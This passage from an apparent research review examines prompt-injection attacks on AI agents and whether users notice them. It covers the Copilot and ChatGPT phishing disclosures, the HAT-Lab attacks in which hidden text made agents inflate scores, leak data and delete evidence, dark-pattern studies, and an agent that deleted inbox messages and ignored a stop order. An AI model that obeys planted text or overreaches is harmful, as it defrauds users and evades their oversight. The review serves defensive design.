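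### A stranger's words in the assistant's answer

Several disclosures in 2026 showed how planted text can lead an AI agent to pass an attacker's deception on to the user. In January, Permiso reported to Microsoft that text added to an email could make Copilot, Microsoft's assistant, end its summary with what looked like an official security alert and a link. In Permiso's tests, Copilot in Teams followed the added instructions most readily, while Outlook's summarise button sometimes returned a refusal instead of a summary. A user who thinks of Copilot as one product has no reason to expect this difference.

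Microsoft reproduced the problem within a week and confirmed on March 11 that its fixes had reached all affected products. A March 16 assessment in the public vulnerability record, GCVE's *CVE-2026-26133* (2026), lists no exploitation by attackers.

In May, Permiso's *ChatGPhish* described a similar problem with web pages that ChatGPT summarised. Links and images from a page could appear in the answer with no label showing their source. An image could be a QR code, which the user would scan with a phone, bypassing any link checks on the computer. OpenAI's bug-reporting programme marked Permiso's first report as not reproducible and the revised one as a duplicate of an earlier report.

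*The AI Is the Phisher*, from another security company, Radware, describes planted text that led assistants to produce a fake page tailored to the user's request, such as a shop's checkout for someone looking for headphones. When Radware retested, it could no longer reproduce its attacks on Copilot or ChatGPT.

Radware also explains why people might fall for this. A phishing email usually arrives uninvited, but the user expects an assistant's answer because she has just asked for it. The answer also concerns the task at hand and comes from a product she or her employer chose. She may have learned to inspect links from strangers, but a link in the answer doesn't appear to come from a stranger.

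Permiso calls the effect "trust transfer". Both companies sell security products. Their reports show that planted content could appear in answers, but neither company measured how users reacted, so the reports don't show how many people would believe it. Studies of AI-written text in other fields offer some indirect evidence.

In *Lost Before Translation* (2026), participants read two scientific texts, either in the original or after AI models had retold them about a hundred times in succession. They found the retold versions more credible, and their trust ratings were 0.74 points higher for one text and 1.18 points higher for the other. The retelling had made hedged statements more assertive, much as a request from Harlow turned into a fact. It had less effect on what readers intended to do. A single summary presumably changes a text far less than a hundred retellings.

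In *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation* (2026), participants read AI-generated dialogues about health, some of them pseudoscientific. How credible they found the content did not correlate with whether they thought an AI was involved. Believing that a machine wrote something may therefore not be enough to make it seem more credible. If the assistant's answers do gain credibility, the cause may be their polished wording, or the user's good experience with that assistant, which this study didn't examine.

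A link to the source can replace the missing cues by letting the user open the original and see the address, but people may treat the link itself as reassurance. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) found that people rated a chatbot's answers as more trustworthy when they had citations, in an experiment that included both random and accurate citations. Several people interviewed for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) took sources as evidence that the system had gathered support for its answer. A link below the Harlow summary would correctly show that the claim came from an email, but it could reassure the user even though the email itself is suspect.

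### People and agents on the same websites

Researchers have compared people and agents more directly on manipulative websites than on emails. These sites use designs, often called dark patterns, that push users into choices they don't want. Examples include boxes ticked in advance and false claims that a product is about to sell out. Dark patterns aren't always fraud, since a legitimate business may use them, but they also raise the question of what an agent notices on the user's behalf.

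Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Obvious Invisible Threat*, tested six agents on 234 altered web pages. The agents were OpenAI's Operator and five models, released between May 2024 and March 2025, that controlled a browser through the same software. Thirty-nine people each did six of the same tasks using an invented person's details. The researchers told both the people and the agents to protect privacy.

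In their new attack, fine-print injection, they placed harmful commands in a privacy policy, along with a false reason for collecting data the task didn't need. Unlike hidden text, fine print is visible to a human reader. The table gives the share of tasks in which each manipulation succeeded.

| Manipulation | Operator | Other five agents | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands in fine print | 18% | 41–74% | 90% |
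| Form asking for irrelevant private data | 8% | 18–77% | 74% |
| Link to a phishing page | 0% | 3–38% | 38% |
| Paid subscription switched on in advance | 74% | 87–100% | 77% |
| Emotional pressure to subscribe | 0% | 0–3% | 69% |
| Link that freezes the page | 0% | 0–18% | 10% |

Thirty-eight of the 39 people accepted the privacy policy, and 35 went on to enter data that the task didn't call for. This doesn't prove that people are worse than agents at handling fine print. An agent failed if it carried out the planted command, whereas a person failed by accepting the policy and then entering too much data. People also had little reason to guard a made-up person's details.

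The human failure rate for subscriptions switched on in advance is uncertain. The paper's results table gives 76.9%, but its text gives 35.9% and concludes that people are more cautious than agents. If the table is right, people did about as badly as Operator.

The clearest difference was in emotional pressure, which worked on most people but almost never on agents. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the agents' narrow focus on the task. Delegation can therefore protect people from misleading cues, since an agent told to book a flight ignores a plea to join a membership scheme. But the agent also ignores the switch that has already enrolled the user. Operator's low failure rates came with low task completion, between 26% and 51% depending on the manipulation.

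### People overseeing an agent

Having a person supervise the agent might combine the strengths of both. For *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), Tang, Chen and colleagues built 16 websites, each with one manipulative design. They first tested six agents without supervision: Operator, Claude Computer Use, and browser agents running GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

All six agents resisted false urgency, shaming and claims of popularity, but apparently not because they recognized them as manipulation. No agent's written reasoning identified more than six of the 16 designs, and agents often just took the first or cheapest option. Sometimes they noticed a problem and did nothing about it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3 both mentioned a ticked box that agreed to share information but left it ticked. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also noticed a duplicate item in the shopping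 cart and went on to the checkout anyway. Operator did best, avoiding 11 of the designs and stopping to ask the user about the other five.

In the second phase, 22 people each did eight tasks alone and oversaw Operator on the other eight by watching recordings. Letting the recording run counted as approval, and skipping the task counted as disagreement. The table shows the share of people who avoided each of eight designs.

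| Manipulative design | Working alone | Overseeing Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Bad defaults, such as a ticked box | 33.3% | 80.0% |
| Trick questions | 45.5% | 81.8% |
| Item slipped into the cart | 70.0% | 100.0% |
| Bait and switch | 70.0% | 91.7% |
| Forced communication or disclosure | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Hidden information | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| False signs of what others chose | 100.0% | 90.9% |
| Registration that seems compulsory | 40.0% | 25.0% |

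According to the paper's text, oversight helped with 14 of the 16 designs, but the table shows better results for 10, no change for 4 and worse results for 2. The 14 probably includes the 4 unchanged designs, which everybody avoided in both conditions. Each percentage is based on only 10 to 12 people, so the fall for registration from 40% to 25% would be 4 people out of 10 compared with 3 out of 12.

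Operator may account for much of the improvement. If the recordings matched the first phase, Operator had already avoided 11 of the designs, and an overseer only had to let it continue. On those 11, at least 90% of overseers avoided the manipulation. The other five, where Operator stopped to ask, are a better test of people's own judgment. On these, people working alone avoided the manipulation 33% of the time on average, and people overseeing Operator did so 54% of the time. The pause seems to have helped, but overseers still failed to avoid the manipulation in nearly half of their decisions. Some people thought it normal for a site to require an account, and Operator didn't tell them when it asked that the account was optional.

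Participants also noticed manipulative designs less often when they oversaw the agent. They reported noticing none after 66% of the tasks they oversaw, compared with 59% of the tasks they did alone. Tang and colleagues call this attentional tunnelling, because people watched the item the agent had chosen and ignored the rest of the page. One participant said of the agent's choice, "I did not even see other ones." Thirteen participants had to guess why Operator had done something. Participants watched recordings, so they couldn't scroll around the page as a user supervising a live agent might.

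Overseers could therefore avoid more manipulation while recognising less of it. They often stopped a task when the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms without scrolling through them. That may be a sensible policy, but the study can't show whether it reflected better judgment. Every website contained a manipulative design, so the researchers couldn't measure how often the same people would stop an agent on an honest site.

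Later studies disagree about how newer agents compare with people. *SusBench* (Guo, Wolfe and colleagues, 2025) added manipulative designs to 55 real shopping and service websites and found similar weaknesses in 29 participants and five agents. Both groups avoided preselected options, tricky wording and hidden information less than half the time, but avoided shaming and fake social proof more than 85% of the time. In *DECEPTICON* (2025), manipulation succeeded on 200 people in about a third of tasks and on agents in more than 70%. Larger models and those that reasoned more were easier to manipulate. Differences in websites and tasks may explain part of the disagreement, but neither study supports the assumption that a more capable model will resist manipulation.

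*Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces* (June 2026) reports the most relevant result for the Harlow email. GPT-5.1 consistently failed to detect that a shop had redirected it to a different domain or changed a price along the way. Under one set of instructions, Claude 4.5 Sonnet went wrong in 90% of the tasks with a changed price. Software can easily compare two domains or two prices, so a designer who wants the comparison made every time should program it as a separate check rather than rely on the model to make it.

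### The missing test

No published experiment appears to have had people judge the same phishing message both directly and through an AI summary. Li and colleagues' study of manipulated agents doesn't make this comparison, because its participants were already working through an agent. Tang and colleagues compared people with and without an agent, but on websites, and the agent acted for people instead of summarising what it read.

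The nearest design for email is a study in *PiMRef* (2025), in which ten people judged raw emails and ten others judged the same emails with AI explanations that highlighted who the sender claimed to be and what the email asked the reader to do. Both groups could see the original email, so the comparison measures what an assistant can add, not what is lost when its summary replaces the message. All 20 participants had a background in computer science. *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025) offers another useful design for security tasks, in which participants worked alone and then with an AI, or in the reverse order.

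The missing experiment could randomly assign people to one of four versions of the Harlow email. One group would read the original and another a plain summary. A third would read the summary with an added line about the unfamiliar domain and the changed account number. The fourth would read the plain summary word for word, but presented as an email from Harlow. Every group would also need to judge harmless messages, including one about a genuine change of bank, so that researchers could tell better judgment from a general reluctance to pay.

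Comparing the original with the plain summary would show the total effect of delegating the reading. Comparing the plain summary with the same words presented as Harlow's email would show how much more credible the claim seems when it comes from the assistant. The version with the added line would show how much of the lost protection a designer can restore.

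## Measuring whether users notice a compromised agent

Researchers have measured how often people notice that an agent has gone wrong, but not yet how much worse people judge a message when an agent reads it for them. Li and colleagues had 303 people work with agents that were under attack, and few noticed. Several of the figures designers will want to use from this experiment are easy to misread.

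### Nine agents under attack

Li and colleagues built a test platform called HAT-Lab, with nine tasks that people might give to an agent. They recruited people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and gave each person three tasks. A tutorial encouraged them to concentrate on the work so that they wouldn't treat the session as a security test. The agents ran on GPT-4o, which carried out the attacks in 98.9% of trial runs.

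The last column of the table is an inference about what a careful user could have checked.

| Task | What went wrong | What could have exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Writing cover letters | White text in a job advert told the agent to write "Universität" for "University" | The odd spelling |
| Choosing a job candidate | Hidden text in a CV exaggerated the candidate's qualifications | Reading the CVs |
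| Writing a medical report | Hidden text in a depression questionnaire made the agent report too high a score | Adding up the answers |
| Judging a programmer's code | A comment in the code misled the agent about its quality | Reading the code |
| Answering a question from the web | A planted page told the agent to switch off its search tool and invent sources | Opening the sources |
| Choosing a software package | A false guide in the agent's files led it to recommend a malicious package | Looking up the package's official name |
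| Booking a medical appointment and a flight | The agent mentioned the user's health in the flight booking | Reading the booking |
| Replying to emails | A planted email made the agent send out private information and delete both messages | Almost nothing left in the mailbox |
| Comparing ride prices | A tampered tool description added $10 to one company's fare | That company's own price |

The flight booking is an example of overreach, an agent action outside the user's task, whether or not an attacker caused it. Here the agent simply carried information over from one job to the next.

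Each participant also received one of three kinds of warning:

- A static notice appeared once, at the start, much like a cookie banner.
- A persistent reminder, made up of an icon and a short warning, accompanied every response from the agent.
- An interrupting alert stopped the work when the agent produced suspicious output, and the user had to acknowledge it before continuing.

A questionnaire for each task asked whether the participant had noticed anything unusual or questionable in the agent's output. Li and colleagues counted both "yes" and "unsure" as perceiving a risk. To count as identifying the attack, a participant also had to describe it correctly. An office manager who finds something odd in the Harlow summary has perceived a risk, but she has identified the attack only if she can say that an email made the agent change the account number.

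People said they had noticed something unusual (the perception rate) in 8.6% of tasks with the static notice, 20.0% with the persistent reminder and only 25.0% with the interrupting alert, even though that alert had just stopped their work. The identification rate rose from 2.7% with the static notice to 17.2% with the interrupting alert.

### Counting people and counting tasks

The paper's abstract says that only 8.6% of participants perceived the attacks, but this figure covers only the static-notice group. It also seems to be a percentage of tasks rather than people. The results tables list 183 people in that group, and no whole number out of 183 rounds to 8.6%. If each person is counted once for each of three tasks, there are 549 reports, and 47 of them make 8.6%. The other percentages fit the same method.

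| Warning | People | Task reports | Reports of something odd | Perception rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static notice | 183 | 549 | 47 | 8.6% |
| Persistent reminder | 60 | 180 | 36 | 20.0% |
| Interrupting alert | 60 | 180 | 45 | 25.0% |
| All participants | 303 | 909 | 128 | 14.1% |

The share who noticed is higher when counted by participant. Li and colleagues also compare 85 participants who perceived an attack with 218 who didn't, so 28% of the sample presumably noticed something in at least one of their three tasks.

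The group sizes are a more serious problem. Li and colleagues say they randomly assigned people to the three warnings in groups of 101, 103 and 99, but their results tables list groups of 183, 60 and 60, with no explanation for the change. Random assignment makes it reasonable to attribute a difference between groups to the warnings, but it's unclear whether the groups in the results were formed that way. They differed in at least one respect, with IT professionals making up 48% of the reminder group but only 35% of the alert group.

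Every task contained an attack, so the experiment also can't show how often people would report something odd when nothing was wrong. If 8% of people would answer "yes" or "unsure" about an uncompromised agent's work, a perception rate of 8.6% means hardly anyone detected the attacks. The reminder and the alert could also have made people more suspicious of everything, like the wary user in the earlier example.

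The identification rates partly address this objection, because general suspicion doesn't help people describe a specific attack. When the rates are converted into task reports, people seem to have been able to explain the attack in about 15 of the 47 cases where they noticed something after a static notice, and in about 31 of 45 with the alert. But if the alert told them what was suspicious, some may only have been repeating it.

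The questionnaire may also have affected the results. At the end of the example questionnaire for the cover-letter task, participants learn that one letter contained manipulated content and are asked how serious such a problem would be. If they answered it right after the task, they began the next one knowing that the study's agents could be manipulated, which would probably have made them more watchful. If they answered it at the end of the session, they had to remember what they had noticed up to half an hour earlier.

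Li and colleagues also conclude that people know which tasks are risky but don't act more safely. Participants rated the medical attack the most severe, at 4.33 out of 5, yet noticed only 7.3% of the attacks in that task. But participants gave this rating after reading about the attack, so it doesn't show that they recognised the danger while working.

### Where the alert helped

The alert's effect varied greatly between tasks. The perception rate rose from 9.8% with the static notice to 50% with the alert for web search, and from 6.3% to 40% for cover letters. It rose only from 7.9% to 15% for ride prices and from 9.3% to 15% for email.

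Li and colleagues explain the difference by verification cost, the time and effort a user needs to check whether a claim or action is sound. A user interrupted by an alert during a web search can open one of the cited sources and find that it doesn't exist. The strange spelling in the cover letter is visible on the page. But the user would have to look up the price without the agent to discover the inflated fare.

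In the email attack, the agent had deleted both the attacker's message and its own reply, so someone who responded to the alert by searching the mailbox carefully would probably have found nothing. An alert can't help much if the attack has removed the evidence, unless the software keeps a record that the agent can't delete.

These comparisons rest on few people. With 60 participants in the alert group and three sets of tasks, only about 20 would have seen the alert in each task. The rates correspond to about 10 people for web search, 8 for cover letters, and 3 each for ride prices and email. The gap between the highest and lowest rates is large enough to take seriously, but 3 people out of 20 are too few to tell whether the alert had any effect on email.

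Li and colleagues argue that a warning must interrupt people to be effective. Their evidence for this is weaker than they suggest, because the persistent reminder didn't interrupt anyone and still had a perception rate of 20%. The difference between its 36 reports out of 180 and 45 out of 180 could easily be chance. The reminder also has the practical advantage of appearing beside every response, whether or not software recognises an attack.

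Li and colleagues planted the attacks themselves, so they knew when an alert was needed. A real product would need a detector to trigger the alert, and the detector would miss some attacks and interrupt some harmless work. The experiment therefore measures how people respond to correctly timed alerts, and a product with an imperfect detector would probably do worse. If a detector were accurate enough to trust on its own, the software could block the action without relying on the user to notice the attack.

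### Confidence and expertise

About three-quarters of the participants were confident they could spot problems in an AI system's output. Li and colleagues found that this confidence did not predict how well they did. The perception rate was 8.0% among people with high confidence and 8.9% among those with low confidence, a difference well within chance. How often people said they double-checked AI output did not predict their performance in this analysis either.

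Other attitudes were also associated with noticing. People who said the agent's output didn't match their expectations perceived a risk in 24.3% of tasks, compared with 6.9% for everyone else, and the gap was similar for people who had little trust in the output. Li and colleagues interpret both as signs of a protective, questioning attitude. But the questionnaire asked about consistency and trust after the task, so noticing the attack may have caused the low ratings.

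Li and colleagues claim that experts notice a compromised agent less often than other people do, which they call the "expert's paradox". IT professionals had lower perception rates than other participants with all three warnings, at 6.8% against 9.6% with the static notice, 18.4% against 21.5% with the reminder, and 22.2% against 26.5% with the alert. Li and colleagues suggest that professionals concentrate on the quality of what an agent produces and assume the process behind it is sound.

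The paper gives no statistical test of these differences. IT professionals made 44 reports in 357 tasks (12.3%), and other people made 84 in 552 (15.2%). A gap that large would arise by chance about one time in five, even before allowing for each person having done three tasks. "Expert" is also a generous label, because an IT professional has no special knowledge of medical questionnaires or taxi fares.

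The two programming tasks should be a fairer test. IT professionals noticed 0% and 9.1% of the attacks on these tasks, and others noticed 8.1% and 13.5%. These rates would fit 22 professionals and 37 others, in which case the number who noticed differs by three people on each task. Li and colleagues also gave this set of tasks to people with relevant backgrounds, so some of the "general users" were probably competent programmers or health workers.

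People with a master's degree or doctorate noticed 4.6% of attacks, compared with 10.7% for people with less education, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. But a degree isn't the same as expertise in the task, so this doesn't show that a designer should trust an experienced bookkeeper's judgment about payments less than a beginner's.

### When a warning makes people trust the agent more

At the end of the session, participants said how their trust in AI systems had changed. Among those who had missed an attack, people shown the reminder or the alert often reported a greater increase in trust than those shown only the static notice. One IT professional who hadn't noticed anything wrong said the alert "improved my overall sense of safety".

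This reaction makes some sense. A product that warns its users suggests that someone has thought about the dangers and is watching for them, and if the warnings work, it does deserve more trust than it would without them. Trust becomes miscalibrated when the user takes a warning as reassurance and doesn't look at what it was about. The browser padlock had a similar effect.

Li and colleagues' evidence for the effect is a chart and a handful of comments, which could have another explanation. The reminder and the alert helped some people notice the attack, probably including many of the more suspicious ones. Those who still missed it would then be more trusting, on average, than those who missed it after a static notice, even if the warnings changed nobody's trust. A better comparison would include everyone who saw each warning, whether or not they noticed the attack.

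The pleasantness ratings need similar care because people in the alert group who missed the attack despite the alert gave a higher average rating (4.59 out of 5) than those who noticed it (3.96). Li and colleagues say that people in this group found the experience pleasant, and take this as a sign that users value being interrupted.

Other evidence that warnings raise trust is weak. In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) asked 52 people to rate short passages of advice, some with a disclaimer. One respondent said the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations, which increased confidence in what it said, but this is one person's comment, not a measured effect. The disclaimer's position made no significant difference to how much people said it influenced them. Even when the passage had no disclaimer, people rated the disclaimer's influence at 3.12 out of 5 on average, which suggests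 that designers shouldn't rely on users' own accounts of how a warning affected them.

### Checking the wrong thing

An agent can also fail without an attacker, and a user who can't find its ordinary mistakes is unlikely to find deliberate ones. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each used a coding agent for six short programming tasks. In two tasks, the agent wrote correct code. In two others, its code failed the automatic checks, and a comment pointed to the problem. In the remaining two, it made a silent error, where the code passed the checks but broke one of the task's requirements. The instructions explained that passing the checks didn't guarantee correct code.

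Participants readily found the visible failures, though the design gave them little choice, since they couldn't move on until the code passed. They found and fixed only 28 of 71 silent errors, or 39%. This wasn't because they did nothing. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each attempt got:

| Stage | Tasks with a silent error |
|---|---|
| All tasks | 71 |
| The user did some checking beyond the compulsory checks | 65 |
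| The user checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| The check produced evidence that could reveal the error | 35 |
| The user recognised the error | 30 |
| The user fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more errors without following all of these steps. Most of the drop-off happened before participants had useful evidence to interpret. In 23 tasks, they made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code.

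One task was to calculate how much each gym member owed after charges, refunds and cancellations. The agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the example or trying a sensible-looking test with a cancelled charge wouldn't reveal the error. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal it, because the balance should be zero but the code would still show a debt.

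The office manager could make the same kind of mistake with the Harlow payment. Suppose she checks the amount, invoice number and due date against her records before approving it. All three match, and she feels she has been careful. But they would match whether the account belonged to Harlow or to the criminal, so she could have exposed the fraud only by checking the account number.

Participants' average confidence was almost the same whether or not they had fixed the error. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5. But they spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of that extra time presumably went on fixing the code, so the difference doesn't prove that working more slowly would have helped.

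People's ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were also a better indicator than their confidence of whether they had found the error. The ratings averaged 4.14 when people found it and 3.49 when they missed it. They were informative mainly when compared with the same person's ratings on other tasks, because people who generally rated themselves as thorough didn't necessarily check more than others.

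A visible failure may make people more careful for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent errors in tasks that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues call this result suggestive because only six people contributed to the second figure and the tasks varied greatly in difficulty, with success rates from 8% to 75%.

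Halfway through the session, participants saw how their first three solutions had done. They fixed 28% of silent errors before this and 51% afterwards. In the second half, a larger share of their checks targeted the right thing, and they were better at recognising what the results meant, but they didn't check more often. They had also had more practice by then, which may explain some of the improvement.

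Skill helped in this study, unlike in HAT-Lab. Beginners fixed 17% of silent errors, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although the study had only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. People who can program know which cases are likely to go wrong, and an experienced bookkeeper may similarly know that a new account number matters more than a correct invoice total. Nobody has tested this for payments, and the errors in this study were bugs planted in short Python programs, not attempts to deceive anyone.

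People have similar difficulty supervising agents on the web. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies, each with 12 people, using an agent that shows its plan, actions and screenshots. In one case the agent's log recorded that it had put three items in a shopping cart. The participant believed the log, but the cart held only two.

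Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then designed an interface that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy barely changed, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. Some people who accepted a wrong answer said the agent had followed a reasonable process. A clearer explanation can therefore make a mistake more convincing. The study had 12 participants, so it could have missed a modest improvement in accuracy.

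### Automation bias

Psychologists studied this kind of failure, called automation bias, long before language models. It is the tendency to rely on an automated system instead of checking for oneself, even when evidence against the system is available. It can lead to an omission error, in which a person misses a problem because the system didn't flag it, as when the office manager overlooks a lookalike domain that her agent never mentioned. It can also lead to a commission error, in which a person follows the system's wrong recommendation, such as a proposal to pay the criminal's account.

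The classic experiment comes from aviation research. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) tested whether people on a simulated flight make more mistakes when a computer watches the instruments for them and suggests what to do. According to *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, 80 students each had to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half of them had the computer's help and knew that it sometimes made mistakes and that the instruments were always right.

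The computer failed to announce six of the events. Students with the computer missed an average of 2.44 of these, while students without it missed 0.18. On six other occasions, the computer recommended something that the instruments contradicted. Students followed these recommendations an average of 3.92 times, and only one student never followed any of them.

HAT-Lab has no comparison group that worked without the agent, like the students who flew without the computer. It shows that people often failed to notice a manipulated agent, but not whether they would have done better by reading the CVs, emails and web pages themselves. This isn't obvious for some of the attacks. For example, the hidden text couldn't have influenced a person reading the CVs, but they might have chosen a poor candidate for other reasons. The programming study also lacks this comparison, since every participant worked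 with the agent.

One way to measure the effect is to record a person's own judgment before showing them the system's advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, describes a measure based on how often wrong advice overturns an initially correct judgment. It also cites a meta-analysis, mostly of older medical systems, in which wrong advice made an incorrect clinical decision 26% more likely. Researchers could apply the measure to the Harlow email by asking people to judge the original message before showing them the agent's summary.

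However, a missed attack isn't always automation bias. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, argue that the term applies only if the person had access to evidence that contradicted the system. By that definition, it covers a user who never opened the invented sources in HAT-Lab's search task, but not one whose agent secretly sent an email and deleted it, because that user had no evidence to overlook. An average over all nine tasks therefore mixes careless users with users who had no real chance of noticing the attack.

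Jovchevski and colleagues also distinguish people who never look at the contrary evidence from people who see it and follow the system anyway. Displaying Harlow's old and new account numbers side by side could help an office manager in the first group, who wouldn't otherwise have looked them up. It would do less for one in the second, who sees that the number has changed and assumes the agent must have checked it. HAT-Lab's perception rates can't separate the two groups.

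More recent research fits HAT-Lab's finding about the effort of checking. In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, Romeo and Conti (2025) reviewed 35 experiments with 19,774 participants in total. Drawing also on earlier reviews, they report that people are more likely to trust a system too much when its output is harder to check. Explanations often don't solve the problem, and both very technical and very simple ones can increase misplaced trust. They recommend designs that get users to check for themselves.

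The size of the bias depends on the people and the work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of it in nine studies and none in four others. All four had experts doing tasks that suited their work, while many of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the result. HAT-Lab's participants were also paid volunteers, and none stood to lose money or a job. An office manager who will have to explain a missing $4,180 has more reason to check, but she also has many other invoices to process.

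Skitka's results also complicate the idea that people fail to check a system because they overrate it. The students estimated that the computer announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%, yet they still missed events that it failed to announce. People can say they distrust an agent and still leave the checking to it, so surveys of trust are a poor substitute for watching what users do. Persuading users that agents are unreliable may therefore not make them check more.

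Students with the computer still did better overall, responding correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for those without it. The computer helped them with events they would otherwise have missed. An agent that reads every supplier email could similarly catch more frauds in total than a busy office manager would on her own. But the computer's mistakes in the flight task were random, whereas a criminal can try different emails on the same agent until he finds one that it gets wrong.

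## Choosing which actions need a person's approval

In HAT-Lab, people missed most attacks even when an alert had just interrupted them, so having an agent ask the user about every action isn't enough to make it safe. Asking is one of six options a designer has for each action.

| Option | How it works | Example for the office manager's agent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run it freely | The agent acts and its software keeps a record | Searching the mailbox | Nobody stops a mistake |
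| Confine it | A technical limit caps the damage, whatever the model decides | A payment account that holds only $5,000 | Someone has to set up and maintain the limit |
| Apply a standing rule | The user decides in advance about a kind of action | "Pay known suppliers if the invoice matches an order" | The rule may not fit a later case |
| Have a model review it | A second model compares the action with the user's request | Checking that a reply answers the supplier's question | The reviewer makes mistakes, and the user may not see its reasons |
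| Ask the user | The agent waits for an answer | Sending documents to a new contact | People approve things they shouldn't |
| Forbid it | The software always refuses | Deleting payment records | It also blocks the rare legitimate case |

Software outside the model has to enforce whichever option the designer chooses. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and didn't stop when she told it to. Her instruction was only text in the prompt, whereas software outside the model can hold or refuse a tool call before it runs.

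### A procedure for sorting actions

A designer can sort actions by how much harm each could do, whether the user could undo it, whom it affects and whether untrusted content influenced it. Yan classifies tools similarly, by type of action, sensitivity of the data and whether the effects reach beyond the user's environment. OpenAI's analysis of sources and sinks adds the influence of untrusted content. The steps below combine these ideas, but nobody has tested them as a sequence.

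1. Decide whether the agent needs the action for its job. If it doesn't, forbid the action or remove the tool.
2. Estimate the worst plausible consequence. If a technical limit would reduce it without stopping useful work, set the limit and then judge the risk that remains.
3. Check whether the user could undo the action and would notice in time. If so, and if it affects only her own files and messages, let it run and keep a record.
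4. If the action reaches other people, spends money or can't be undone, find out where its details came from. A standing rule can cover it if the recipient, amount and account all come from the user's request or from records she already trusts.
5. If untrusted content supplied one of those details, look for a check that doesn't depend on the user. Software can compare two account numbers, and a model can judge whether an action fits the request.
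6. Ask the user if she is likely to know something that would settle the matter. If she would have to find it out elsewhere, hold the action until she has done so.

Step 4 is hard to automate. The email and the user's request sit in the same prompt, so software can't determine which of them led the model to propose an action. It can, however, search for where the action's details appear. If an account number is in the Harlow email and nowhere in the supplier records, it came from the email. Some research systems also attach security labels to data and restrict where labelled data can go. A more cautious designer could treat everything an agent does after opening an outside email as influenced by that email, but an email agent opens one almost immediately, so the rule would cover nearly all its work.

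Step 3 depends on the user noticing what the agent did, because she can restore an archived message only if she knows it's gone. For reversible actions, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel, so that the agent doesn't have to wait for an answer each time.

### Reading, replying and paying

The table applies the procedure to the supplier example.

| Action | Can she undo it? | Whom does it affect? | What did the email supply? | Treatment |
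|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the Harlow email | There is nothing to undo | Only her | All the text | Run freely |
| Save a draft reply | Yes | Only her | The subject | Run freely |
| Tell Harlow's usual address that the invoice arrived | No | Harlow | Very little | Standing rule |
| Send old invoices to the hyphenated address | No | Her firm and Harlow | The address and the request | Ask, since she knows whether Harlow would need them |
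| Pay the account on file | With difficulty | Her firm and Harlow | The amount and due date | Standing rule, if an order matches and the sum is below a limit |
| Replace the account number on file | Yes, until a payment goes out | Her firm and Harlow | The new number | Hold until she has phoned Harlow |

Reading does no damage by itself, but it lets an attacker's text into the prompt, so it affects how the software should treat everything that follows. Reading private records needs more care if the agent can also send messages, because an attacker could use both abilities to steal information.

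The office manager can undo a change to the account number, but the next payment will use the new number, so the designer has to judge the edit by what it makes possible. Asking her "Update Harlow's account?" would achieve little, because she can't tell from a screen whether the number is genuine. If the agent handled six invoices that week, five could go through under the standing rule, and she would deal only with the one that needs a phone call. If Harlow really had changed banks, the precaution would require the call and perhaps cause a short delay.

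### Approval, model review and users' own rules

In August 2026, Yan compared three of the six options in a study of 113 people from outside the software industry. Each person supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of emails, travel and errands. Eleven of the assistant's 18 actions were necessary for the day's tasks. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass, permanently deleting an old timesheet or reading the user's private messages.

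One group had to allow or deny each of the 18 actions. A second group decided only on those that a language model passed to them after reviewing all 18. A third group first wrote four standing rules, one each for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. For each, they could let the assistant go ahead, tell it to ask first or tell it never to act.

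| | Approving every action | Model review | Users' own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach requests that users approved | 96 of 238 | 142 of 308 | 133 of 199 |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent on permissions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The great majority of necessary actions went ahead in all three groups. After adjustment, the group with its own rules blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than the group that approved everything (95% confidence interval 8 to 32 points). Its difference from the model-review group was smaller and was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

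The rules failed mainly because they left decisions for later. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. The "ask" rules triggered prompts for 199 of the group's 245 overreach actions, and participants approved two-thirds of those 199. Only 15 overreach actions ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

The problem is clearest with private information. Every action in the script that involved private information was overreach, so participants would have lost nothing by choosing "never". They couldn't know this in advance, and 23 of the 35 chose "ask". When the assistant later asked those 23, 15 let it read their bank transactions and 17 let it read their private messages.

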